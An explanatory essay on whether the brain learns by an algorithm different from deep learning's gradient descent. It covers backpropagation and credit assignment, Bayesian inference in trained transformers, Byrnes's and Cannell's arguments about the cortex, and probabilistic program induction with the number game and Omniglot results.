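# Does human intelligence rest on a learning algorithm different from deep learning?

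## Gradient descent, credit assignment and what a different algorithm would mean

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most present-day AI systems, trains artificial neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units that loosely resemble nerve cells. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The human brain also learns by changing connections between cells, but people often need only a handful of examples where a deep network needs a great many. Language is a standard case. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) points out that people learn languages from very little experience, while neural networks need many more examples than a human learner receives.

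Researchers disagree about the reason. The brain may learn or reason by a procedure that deep learning lacks, or it may run much the same procedure with different goals, better initial wiring and richer experience. *Brains and backprop*, an essay about forecasting AI progress, calls a version of this choice the secret sauce question. There are three separate issues here: what the brain does, whether that works better than deep learning, and what either answer would mean for building AI. If the brain doesn't use deep learning's method, that alone wouldn't make the method inferior. To borrow the essay's comparison, evolution gave animals legs but not wheels, and that doesn't make wheels a poor way to get around.

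### From synapses to gradients

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, sends a brief electrical pulse (a spike) along a fibre to further cells. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes how strong they are. An artificial network replaces each synapse with a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum before sending it on.

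A learning rule is the procedure that changes a network's connection strengths in response to experience. Inference means using present input and past learning to work out what is probably true. Recognising a friend across the street is inference, and it can happen without changing any connection strengths.

Deep learning trains a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights by a small step in the opposite direction, which is the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

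A network with two weights is enough to show where the difficulty lies. An input x passes through a connection of weight w1 to a middle unit, and from there through a connection of weight w2 to the output, so that y = w2·w1·x. Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(y − 2)². The output is 1, so the loss is 0.5, and the error at the output, y − 2, is −1. The slopes follow from the chain rule of calculus:

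- for w2: (y − 2)·w1·x = −1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.5
- for w1: (y − 2)·w2·x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and w2 by 0.05 to 2.05. The output is now 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.16. A second step brings the output to about 1.70.

The slope for w1 poses a problem because it contains w2. A change in w1 reaches the output only through the second connection, so working out how much w1 should change, or even in which direction, requires knowing the strength of a later connection. If the first connection received a signal computed with −2 instead of w2's true value of 2, w1 would drop to 0.3 and the output would fall to about 0.6, further from the target than at the start.

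Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently. It passes the output error backwards through the network, multiplying by each weight on the way. Here the error of −1 is multiplied by w2 to give −2 at the middle unit, and this value is used to compute the slope for the first connection. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights in the network, however many there are.

There are slower ways to get the same numbers without a backward pass. One could raise w1 from 0.5 to 0.51, run the network again, and see the loss drop from 0.5 to 0.4802, which gives a slope of about −2. But this takes an extra run for each weight, and *Brains and backprop* cites an estimate of about 10¹⁴ synapses for the human brain. Backpropagation and gradient descent are therefore different things. A reader's reply beneath the essay argues that backpropagation is only one way to calculate a gradient, and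 that what matters is whether the brain descends gradients by any means. The author agrees, then asks what other efficient means a brain could have. Much of the later dispute is about that question.

This difficulty is called credit assignment, the problem of finding which connections contributed to an error and how each should change. In the essay's example, a monkey that mistakes a stick for a snake might be too quick to see long things as snakes, or bad at telling wood from skin, and the mistake alone doesn't show which. The survey *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023) explains that credit assignment is hard because an early neuron's effect depends on the connections and activity downstream of it, which is also why it is hard in the two-weight network.

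Credit assignment has other forms too. The review *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) uses the term structural credit assignment for picking out the cues that led to a reward from the distractors around them. An animal must also credit a cue in the right context and work out which of its past actions led to the present reward. Backpropagation is one solution to the structural problem, which is the one most people have in mind when they ask whether the brain does what deep networks do.

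*The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, divides learning into computing and propagating an error, assigning credit, and updating synapses. In the example above, the error is −1, the credit is −2 and −0.5, and the updates are 0.2 and 0.05. A brain could resemble a deep network in one of these steps and differ in another.

### Five ways to differ

"The brain uses a different algorithm" can mean several things, some of which have little to do with algorithms. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper that uses deep networks to model altered states of consciousness, describes a research programme that varies a network's objective, architecture, learning rule and training data, and compares the results with brains. For this debate, the inference procedure also belongs on that list.

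The objective is the quantity that the learning process increases or decreases. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) propose that the brain optimizes cost functions (another name for losses), and that these differ between brain areas and change during development. If they are right, a brain could follow gradients much as an artificial network does and still learn something very different, because it is minimizing different losses. In that case, an engineer who wanted to copy the brain would need to find out what those losses are, rather than find a new way of changing weights.

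In the most literal sense, a different algorithm would be a synaptic learning rule that gradient descent does not describe, even approximately. Etter's survey treats the brain's precise rule as unknown. That rule may compute gradients by some method other than backpropagation, or it may not follow gradients at all. Only the second would depart from deep learning's principle, so evidence against backpropagation alone does not settle the question, although people often treat it as if it did.

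A difference in inference would show up while the system is thinking. The two-weight network performs the same couple of multiplications for every input. A brain might instead propose an explanation of what it sees, test it against the evidence, and propose another, taking longer over harder cases. That would be a different inference algorithm, even if gradient descent had set the strength of every synapse involved.

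Architecture means which units connect to which, what each unit can compute, and how strong the connections are before any learning. It can make a large difference to how well a network learns a task. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained three kinds of network, all of comparable size, on a memory task in which the network was given 16 cue–target pairs and then had to supply the target for a given cue. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, got every answer right. Mamba, a newer design that reads a sequence by updating an internal state, reached 97.8%, and an older recurrent design called the LSTM scored 0.5%, which is chance.

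Starting strengths also matter. If w1 and w2 both begin at zero in the example above, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes them. McCoy and Griffiths distilled the strong inductive biases of a Bayesian model into a neural network. Inductive biases are preferences for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. The network could then learn formal linguistic patterns from a few examples, and it learned recursion in English better than a standard network did. A person born with useful biases might learn quickly for a similar reason. Whether to call that "a different algorithm" is partly a matter of taste, but it is clearly not a different learning rule.

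If human learning differs from deep learning only in its data, the algorithm is the same. A toddler who turns a cup over and drops it gets information that photographs of cups don't contain, and any learner might do better with that information.

Brain recordings do not clearly distinguish between these possibilities. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison of models in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well. A good match between a network and the visual system is therefore weak evidence that the brain shares any particular feature of that network.

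### Learning by gradient descent, inferring by Bayes' rule

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference could both be part of one account of the mind, though people sometimes present them as rivals. Gradient descent, as used here, is a way of changing a network's weights. Bayesian inference means starting with a probability for each hypothesis and revising it according to how well the hypothesis predicts what one observes. A network trained by gradient descent may do Bayesian inference whenever it runs.

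The reason is a short piece of mathematics, which Agarwal and colleagues set out. Suppose a network trains on many small tasks, each with its own hidden rule θ. In each task it sees some examples, the context c, and must give probabilities for the answer y to a new query x. The loss is cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. For any fixed context and query, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the true probability of each answer given that context and query. The laws of probability let one write that as

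q*(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ

The prediction with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one, which adds up what each possible rule predicts, weighted by how probable the rule is after the examples in the context. A learning algorithm that only reduces the loss therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian predictions, though nobody wrote Bayes' rule into it.

The theorem describes the best possible network given unlimited data and capacity, but doesn't guarantee that a real network will match it. To test real networks, Agarwal and colleagues built tasks in which they could calculate the right answer exactly. In one of them, every sequence uses a fresh random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. After four pairs, 16 equally likely partners remain for a new symbol, which is exactly 4 bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings and the network trained on only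 100,000 samples, so it could not have memorized them. Across tests of this kind, small transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct uncertainty, while the errors of simpler networks of matching size were orders of magnitude larger. Ruling out used symbols is a simple kind of Bayesian inference, but the match was similarly close on a harder task that required tracking a hidden state as it changed at random.

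A tougher test makes the network decide what kind of rule it faces. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), each mapping of 16 symbols was equally likely to be a shift (add the same number each time, wrapping round at 16) or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. The first input-output pair fits both kinds equally well. If the second pair fits the same shift, the odds of a shift rise to 15 to 1, since an arbitrary mapping would produce that match one time in 15. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, to 210 to 1. Three examples are therefore enough for near-certainty, and a system can use them without changing any weights.

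A transformer with 2.8 million parameters did this fairly well when the symbols were fixed integers, with an average error of 0.12 bits. When the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, it failed completely (1.28 bits), even though each sequence began with a key to their order. Networks up to 112 times larger failed too. Relabelling the symbols would not affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When the rules needed no arithmetic, such as mappings that undo themselves when applied twice, the network handled changing symbols to within about 0.01 bits. Dalal and colleagues also tested leading language models on these tasks and found roughly Bayesian behaviour, but with errors about 55 times larger than those of the small specialist network. They call that figure directional because the measurements were crude.

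So gradient descent can produce Bayesian inference, within limits that depend on the task and on how the network receives its input. This claim is about the trained network's predictions, and Agarwal and colleagues state that it does not cover probabilities over the weights.

Researchers call this kind of adaptation, in which the current input changes the network's behaviour, in-context learning. In-weight learning instead changes the connection strengths. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives two theoretical interpretations of in-context learning. In the first, the network performs Bayesian inference over a hidden source of the data. In the second, its layers carry out something like steps of gradient descent on the examples in the input, and results on simple regression tasks support this. Gradient descent can therefore occur in either kind of learning, and evidence that people reason in a Bayesian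 way would not alone rule out that they learned to do so by following gradients.

### The cortex in outline

Most of the argument about the brain's learning rule concerns the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Its main cells are pyramidal neurons, which receive signals through branching fibres called dendrites. The basal dendrites spread out close to the cell body, the part of the neuron that holds the nucleus. A long apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the cortex and ends there in a set of branches called the apical tuft.

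Feedforward connections run from areas near the senses to areas that process more complex features, and feedback connections run the other way. In the circuit that Etter describes, input arrives at the basal dendrites and contextual signals at the apical ones. Smaller inhibitory cells can block the apical signals or let them through, depending partly on signals about reward and attention. Feedback could thus reach a different part of a neuron from the input and influence how the neuron's synapses change.

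This is why apical dendrites come up so often. Backpropagation needs a route for error information to travel backwards, and cortical feedback looks like a candidate. But synapses generally carry signals one way, so the feedback has to use separate synapses, and no obvious mechanism makes their strengths match those of the forward ones. In the two-weight example, a second fibre would somehow have to carry the value of w2 back.

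Neuroscientists have also doubted that the brain could send each neuron its own teaching signal. Backpropagation requires such a vectorized signal, which varies with each neuron's contribution to the error, but the brain might instead broadcast a single scalar value to all neurons. Researchers at MIT have looked for vectorized signals in living brains, and Scheib et al. (2026) suggest that rapid learning may depend on how pyramidal neurons combine signals in the apical tuft.

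### The positions

Some researchers hold that the brain runs a learning or inference algorithm that deep learning lacks and nobody has yet identified, and that this algorithm explains human intelligence. Others propose a specific algorithm, probabilistic program inference, in which the mind looks for the programs that best explain what it has observed. These programs can include random choices, and the mind weighs each one by its prior probability and its fit to the observations. A number of neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers disagree with both views and argue that the brain approximates gradient descent, using the cortex's own feedback to do roughly the job of backpropagation. Still others attribute the difference between human intelligence and deep learning to the goals and wiring that evolution supplied and the experience that a human life provides, rather than to the learning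 rule.

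## The case for an undiscovered brain algorithm

In *Brains and backprop* (2018), Jacob Lagerros pointed out that people still outdid deep learning at many things, from playing football to knowing, without trying it, that driving off a cliff is a bad idea. He saw two possible explanations. Either AI was still a deep conceptual problem and human-level systems would need entirely new learning algorithms, or it was an engineering problem and they would need much better versions of existing algorithms and better hardware. His "secret sauce question" is which explanation is right.

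Lagerros cared about the answer because he was trying to forecast AI. If human-level AI requires an undiscovered algorithm, it is probably further off, because someone has to discover the algorithm and then do all the engineering.

Answering the question directly seems to require deep knowledge of current AI research. Lagerros proposed a shortcut, which is to find out whether the brain learns by gradient descent with backpropagation. The brain uses about as much energy as a laptop and learns from far fewer examples than it has adjustable connections. If it does this without backpropagation, evolution must have produced another remarkable algorithm. If it does use backpropagation, evolution and human engineers independently arrived at the same solution, and deep learning is probably on the right track.

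### What evolution could have built

If neuroscience showed that the brain doesn't use backpropagation, the result would be hard to interpret, because evolution might have been unable to produce it. Lagerros therefore distinguishes between biologically actual, plausible and possible algorithms. The actual algorithm is the one the brain runs. A plausible algorithm is one that evolution could have produced, given pressures such as the need to save energy. A possible algorithm is one that a collection of cells could run, even if evolution would never produce it. Wings and fins were plausible for humans, since other animals have them. Wheels are implausible because a wheel must be separate from its axle, and it's hard to see how an animal would evolve into two pieces, though a designer might be able to make one that way.

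| Status of backpropagation in the brain | What Lagerros infers |
|---|---|
| Biologically impossible | Unclear; there might be several secret sauces |
| Possible, but not plausible | The same |
| Plausible, but not what the brain does | There is probably a secret sauce, and human-level AI is far off |
| What the brain actually does | There is probably no secret sauce, and human-level AI is closer |

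The argument that the brain has a secret sauce because backpropagation is biologically plausible but the brain doesn't use it assumes, as Lagerros states, that the best available solution would have evolved if it were biologically plausible. This seems too strong, because evolution works through small changes and can get stuck with a worse design. The human eye, for example, has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the retina, while an octopus's eye, with the fibres behind, has none. If the brain doesn't use backpropagation, that is some evidence that it has something better, but it could also have something worse and make up for it in other ways.

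The bottom row is also shaky. A brain that used backpropagation could still have an inference procedure or an architecture that deep learning lacks.

Lagerros thinks AI researchers have reason to care whether the brain uses backpropagation, even though they already use it themselves. He considers a comparison with the sprinter Usain Bolt, who wouldn't run faster if told that his starting stance was optimal, but thinks AI is different because its experiments are slow and fail for confusing reasons. A test can occupy processors for weeks, and the right algorithm may not work at all if its settings are slightly wrong. Researchers therefore need some reason to persist with one idea through many failures and drop another.

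### Gradients, representations and other sauces

Lagerros asked the reader who had told him that gradient descent matters more than backpropagation how else a brain could find gradients efficiently. The reader replied that finding a gradient amounts to solving a large set of linear equations, one for each step of the network's calculation. Backpropagation solves them in order, from the last step to the first, but other methods exist, including some that work on many equations at once.

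The two-weight network from earlier gives a small example. The error signal at the output is y − 2, and the signal at the middle unit is w2 times the output's signal. Suppose both signals start at zero and both units update simultaneously, each using the other's current value. After one round, the output's signal is −1 and the middle unit's is still 0. After two rounds, the middle unit's signal is −2, the correct value, without a coordinated backward pass. This might suit a brain, where everything runs at once, but it doesn't solve the whole problem because the middle unit still needs the value of w2.

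Another reader suggested that the brain could make random changes to its connections and undo those that worsen performance, a process that roughly follows the gradient over time. A similar method, evolution strategies, is competitive with backpropagation for training networks from rewards but does much worse for training them from labelled examples.

Lagerros's table should therefore be about gradient descent. This matters because Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that real brains are highly unlikely to rely on backpropagation itself, which on the original table would point towards a secret sauce (or towards nothing, if backpropagation was never plausible). But EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* (2026) describes a theory in which cortical networks approximate, in real time, the form of backpropagation that engineers use for sequences.

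Another reader replied that Lagerros puts too much weight on learning and too little on how the mind represents knowledge. Linguists have long argued that children hear too little speech to work out a language from nothing, so inborn grammatical instincts must narrow the options. Even if we discovered that children do backpropagation whenever they hear a sentence, we would still know little about their grammar, because backpropagation can train many kinds of systems. The reader also mentioned capsule networks, which the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton designed to represent three-dimensional objects in a more human way than standard image networks do. Both kinds of network learn by backpropagation, so any advantage of capsules would have to come from their architecture.

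I find this the more damaging of the replies for Lagerros's shortcut, if not for his question.

 
Someone could learn exactly how synapses change and still not know what makes people intelligent.

Other readers disagreed about how much is missing. One expected that several key ideas were missing and cited long-term memory as an unsolved problem that might require changes to the architecture. Another guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given 2017's computers, software tools and data, could have come close to the best results of 2017 in about three years. If so, most of the progress between 1990 and 2017 came from better computers, software and data rather than deep new ideas. When asked later how his view had changed, Lagerros said he hadn't thought about the subject since and hadn't come across any key new evidence, though he hadn't been looking.

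### Byrnes's argument from the cortex

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued for an undiscovered brain algorithm in 2025, and his argument doesn't depend on backpropagation. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings, and that this algorithm is basically the key to human intelligence.

For people who don't accept that, Byrnes has a fallback argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, so there wasn't much time to add complicated new machinery. Yet the same design, without modification, went on to produce science, computers and rockets, which natural selection on the African savannah can't have directly prepared it for. (Byrnes also lists farming, a weaker example, since hunter-gatherers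 had long encouraged useful plants and burned land to attract game.) A fairly simple, general method of figuring things out would explain this better than a huge collection of special-purpose tricks.

Byrnes then argues that nobody knows what the method is. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of characteristic neurons and connections, and there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation capable of vision, language and scientific work, but the existing simulations are only toy models. In 2020 Byrnes favoured one candidate, probabilistic program inference, but the 2025 argument doesn't depend on any particular candidate.

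The human brain shows that some physical system can do these things on little energy, but it doesn't show that the system's algorithm is unfamiliar or that deep learning can't reach the same abilities in another way. Biological networks are strange enough that researchers might fail to recognise a known algorithm running in one, as a critic of Byrnes replied. Byrnes believes that large language models will never reach these abilities, but he doesn't argue for this where he says so.

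### Learning from scratch

Byrnes explains his first premise more fully in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026. A system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. A deep network with random weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the brain do too. Together they make up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The main exceptions are the brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth.

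This view differs from the blank slate because the genome can still supply the learning rule, the inference procedure, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. A region could also learn an innate behavior from scratch. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. Another part of its brain could learn how by trial and error.

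On this view, the cortex shouldn't be responsible for any useful behaviour that a baby hasn't learned, so newborns offer a natural test. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, or stick out their own tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. And by three months, a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

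More evidence comes from granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify exactly which inputs each one receives, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells. If the mixing is random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals have to learn how to interpret them.

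He also sees this as a way for evolution to avoid the hardest part of credit assignment. In the two-weight network, it would mean leaving w1 at a random value and training only w2, whose slope doesn't depend on any later connection. That would be hopeless with one middle unit, but with a very large number of random middle units, some will be useful by luck. This is an alternative to sending errors back through many layers, but it explains only how one layer learns, not how a whole cortex would build up abstract ideas.

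Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has assumed all this for years and found that it helped him explain many facts about psychology and the brain. Others would find this difficult to check. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the premise, and Byrnes expects that Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind with probabilistic programs would too.

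### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Even if all of it described the brain, that would be one bit for about every 17,000 of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, and the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

The genome can't contain an arbitrary, synapse-by-synapse description of an adult brain. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so naming a target for every synapse would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome holds. Most of that detail must come from experience, chance, or simple rules that the body applies repeatedly.

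A genetic instruction like "connect each cell to its neighbours" can produce any number of synapses. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell suggests that a genome can specify individual connections in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but has to specify whole modules in larger brains. The human primary visual cortex has about 200 million neurons, and he sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than any smaller region.

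So the calculation doesn't rule out strong innate biases, as long as a compact rule can produce them. It doesn't show that the learning algorithm is simple either, because 750 megabytes is plenty of room for a complicated one. One of Byrnes's critics thought the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations. The critic argued that 20 would easily fit in the genome, and that a single all-or-nothing idea is unlikely because evolution proceeds by steps that are each useful. Byrnes answered that AI researchers already know about most of the brain's useful components other than the cortex, and that the cortex is the part they are missing.

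A deep network would pass the same test, because the code that defines and trains it is tiny compared with its learned weights. If the brain learns most of what it knows, one would expect a small genome and a large brain, whether it learns by gradient descent or by something else.

### Uniform cortex and rewired ferrets

The idea of a uniform cortex goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who noticed that its architecture looks much the same everywhere. But while most of the human cortex has six layers, some older parts have three, and the primary visual cortex of primates has more than six. The thickness of the layers and the shape of the neurons also vary from place to place. Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas.

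Byrnes compares these differences to settings and wiring choices within a single algorithm. He points out that the three-layer cortex gradually changes into the six-layer kind. Nobody could turn a program for sorting lists into one for solving logic puzzles through small changes and keep it useful at every step. But one could gradually shrink some layers of a deep network until they vanished, and it would still learn at every step. This is a good argument, but it concerns anatomy, and tissue that changes gradually might still compute in quite different ways at the two ends.

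Rewiring experiments test the idea more directly. Cannell describes a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed detectors for edges at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than with a normal visual cortex. He also cites brain scans of blind people who find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. They process the echoes largely in what would have been visual cortex.

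Neither result would be easy to explain if each area had its own innate program. But a region can be flexible and still start out better suited to one job. The rewired cortex was worse at vision. Cannell thinks the crude surgery might be the reason, while a critic might attribute it to specialization. Cortical areas are also in nearly the same places in everyone, which Cannell concedes seems to favour innate modules. He suggests that location may explain much of this consistency, with the visual cortex becoming visual because signals from the eyes arrive there. These experiments also mostly concern the senses, so they provide less evidence about whether the areas people use for planning or language work the same way.

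A separate difficulty is that if chimpanzees have the same basic algorithm as humans, the algorithm isn't enough to produce science. Something else made the difference, perhaps brain size, or language and the culture that came with it. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, so one can describe it as a scaled-up primate brain. This fits Byrnes's claim that evolution didn't have to invent much. Deep learning has also made much of its progress by scaling up designs that already worked.

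### The same evidence for deep learning

Cannell, writing soon after deep networks learned to play Atari games, drew a very different lesson from this biology. Under his universal learning hypothesis, evolution provides learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and people learn the rest. This much is close to Byrnes's view, but Cannell counts the success of deep learning as evidence for the hypothesis. Simple networks with a general learning algorithm had taken over vision and speech recognition, and some had developed internal representations similar to those of the cortex. This suggested to him that AI researchers had already found roughly the right kind of method.

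He admitted that there was little agreement about how the brain might achieve what backpropagation does. Still, Lillicrap (2020) observes that people have long seen features of deep networks in the cortex's layers and in the hierarchy of its areas. He adds that evolution has also given brains prior knowledge.

Cannell notes that many different learning algorithms, given suitable sensory data, end up with features and connections like those of the cortex. He takes this as support for a single general algorithm, since the data alone can account for the differences between areas. But it also means that we can't infer the algorithm from the features. A ferret's auditory cortex could learn to detect edges by following gradients or by some rule that nobody has thought of. So cortical uniformity is a reason to believe in a general learning algorithm, but Byrnes needs another reason to think that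 the algorithm is new.

### Training, culture and a new sign language

Cannell thought that data mattered most, and that a universal learner growing up in a human body in the real world would become something like a human mind. A critic made a similar argument against Byrnes. Human brains need perhaps 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults, before they can do what makes them impressive. Even a perfect simulation of the cortex would look useless without that training, so the poor results of today's simulations don't prove that the theories behind them are wrong.

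Byrnes partly agreed, and changed his wording to say that a correct theory *could* lead to such a simulation, given a suitable environment and settings. But he thought that existing models of the cortex were too basic for any upbringing to help, and that a good environment would be easy to provide, because bright, curious people teach themselves mathematics or programming from a library or the internet. The critic answered that those people had still learned language from adults and used books that others wrote, and that no child who grew up without human company is known to have become brilliant.

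Byrnes's best reply was the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from came together and created one, with a grammar they can't have learned by imitating adults. Byrnes added that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it.

The example does show that children can give a language structure they had never encountered. But they did it as a group, with people to talk to and strong reasons to communicate, and a language model that learns to predict text has neither. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained artificial agents together in a simulated world, without any human language, and the agents developed a simple code in which combinations of symbols had meanings. The code was far simpler than a human language, but the agents that developed it were neural networks trained by gradient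 descent. The children's achievement also fits the theory of inborn grammatical instincts at least as well as it fits Byrnes's view, because we would expect a brain with a special bias towards grammar to invent one.

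## The case for probabilistic program inference

Unlike Byrnes in 2025, Joshua Tenenbaum and some other cognitive scientists have a specific candidate for the mind's algorithm. They think people learn a new concept by finding a short program that could have produced the examples they saw. Random choices in the program let it describe things that vary, such as the many ways people write the letter A.

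The proposal has four parts. The first is a space of programs, built by combining basic operations, or primitives. The second is a prior, which gives each program a probability before any data come in and usually favours programs that are short or that reuse pieces of earlier ones. The third is a likelihood, which measures how probable the data would be if a particular program had produced them. The fourth is a search, because there are far too many programs to check them all.

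Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

Here h is a program (the hypothesis), d is the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h | d) is the posterior, the program's probability given the data. It equals the program's likelihood times its prior, divided by the sum of these products over all programs.

Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*. An unknown rule turns the list 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7. Most people quickly guess that it repeats every element. A program for this rule might stop if the list is empty, and otherwise write the first element twice and do the same to the rest of the list. A program that stored the example would fit it equally well, but it would have to grow with every new example and couldn't produce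 an output for a list it hadn't stored.

This is mainly a claim about inference, so gradient descent could still have shaped the prior, or the machinery that does the searching.

### The number game

Tenenbaum's number game shows how the arithmetic works. Someone thinks of a rule that picks out certain whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples. One possible rule is "powers of two from 2 to 64", which covers 6 numbers. Another is "even numbers up to 100", which covers 50.

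Both rules allow all four examples. But suppose each example is a random draw from the numbers that fit the rule. The chance of drawing 16 is 1 in 50 under "even numbers" and 1 in 6 under "powers of two". A single example therefore favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

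Now suppose the learner starts out thinking that "even numbers" is ten times as probable, perhaps because people use that rule more often.

| Examples so far | Likelihood ratio for powers of two | Odds after a 10-to-1 prior for even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 6.9 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 58 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | 482 to 1 for powers of two |

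The 10-to-1 prior keeps "even numbers" the more probable hypothesis after one example, but not after two. The learner never has to choose a single hypothesis. To judge whether 10 also fits the rule, it adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that include 10. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that 10 fits is about 55% after the first example and 0.2% after the fourth.

The likelihood alone would mislead the learner. The rule "2, 8, 16 and 64, and nothing else" covers only four numbers, so it makes the data about five times as probable as "powers of two" does. The prior favors "powers of two" because a program that keeps doubling from 2 is shorter than one that doubles but skips 4 and 32. Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, explores a similar balance between preferring specific hypotheses and preferring minimal programs, and reports early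 results in which a system called DeepLog builds fairly complex logic programs from a single example.

The speed also depends on the assumption about sampling. If the learner had suggested 16 and only been told that it fits, 16 would not have favoured either rule, because both predict that answer with certainty. So part of what looks like a powerful learning algorithm here is knowledge about how people choose examples.

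### Characters as programs

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) applied the idea to handwriting. Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a program for drawing it. To test it, they collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, recorded as both images and pen movements.

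A BPL program consists of strokes, each of which begins when the pen touches the page and ends when it lifts. A stroke consists of smaller movements separated by brief pauses. To invent a character, the system chooses how many strokes to use and how many movements each will have. It picks the movements from a library, with each choice depending on the one before, and sets their shape and size. Finally, it chooses whether each stroke starts somewhere new or on an earlier stroke, at its beginning, its end or a point in between. A capital T could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts partway along it.

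Each run of the program produces a slightly different drawing. BPL adds small random changes to the movements, varies where the strokes start, warps the whole figure a little, and simulates the ink. It learns the library and the probabilities, including how many strokes characters tend to have, from 964 characters in 30 alphabets.

To recognize a character, BPL works backwards from an image to a program for drawing it. It first uses a fast method to generate several ways a pen might have drawn the character. It then refines the most promising ones and keeps a handful, weighted by probability. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL adjusts those programs to fit the second image and calculates how probable the second image is, given the first.

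Cognitive scientists call this approach analysis by synthesis, or interpreting a signal by working out what process could have produced it. The idea dates from the 1960s. In 1967, Alvin Liberman and his colleagues argued that listeners understand speech by recovering the movements of the speaker's vocal tract, which would explain how they cope with sounds that vary a lot and blend together.

In the main test, people and machines saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The results, all from 2015, are now history:

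| Learner | Errors with 30 background alphabets | Errors with two different sets of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, optimized for this kind of test | 8.0% | – |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| BPL without learned variation between drawings | 11.0% | – |
| BPL limited to a single stroke | 14.0% | – |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image. A Siamese network compares two images by passing both through the same network.)

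*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes the human error rate as an upper bound, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The figures therefore don't show that BPL was better than people.

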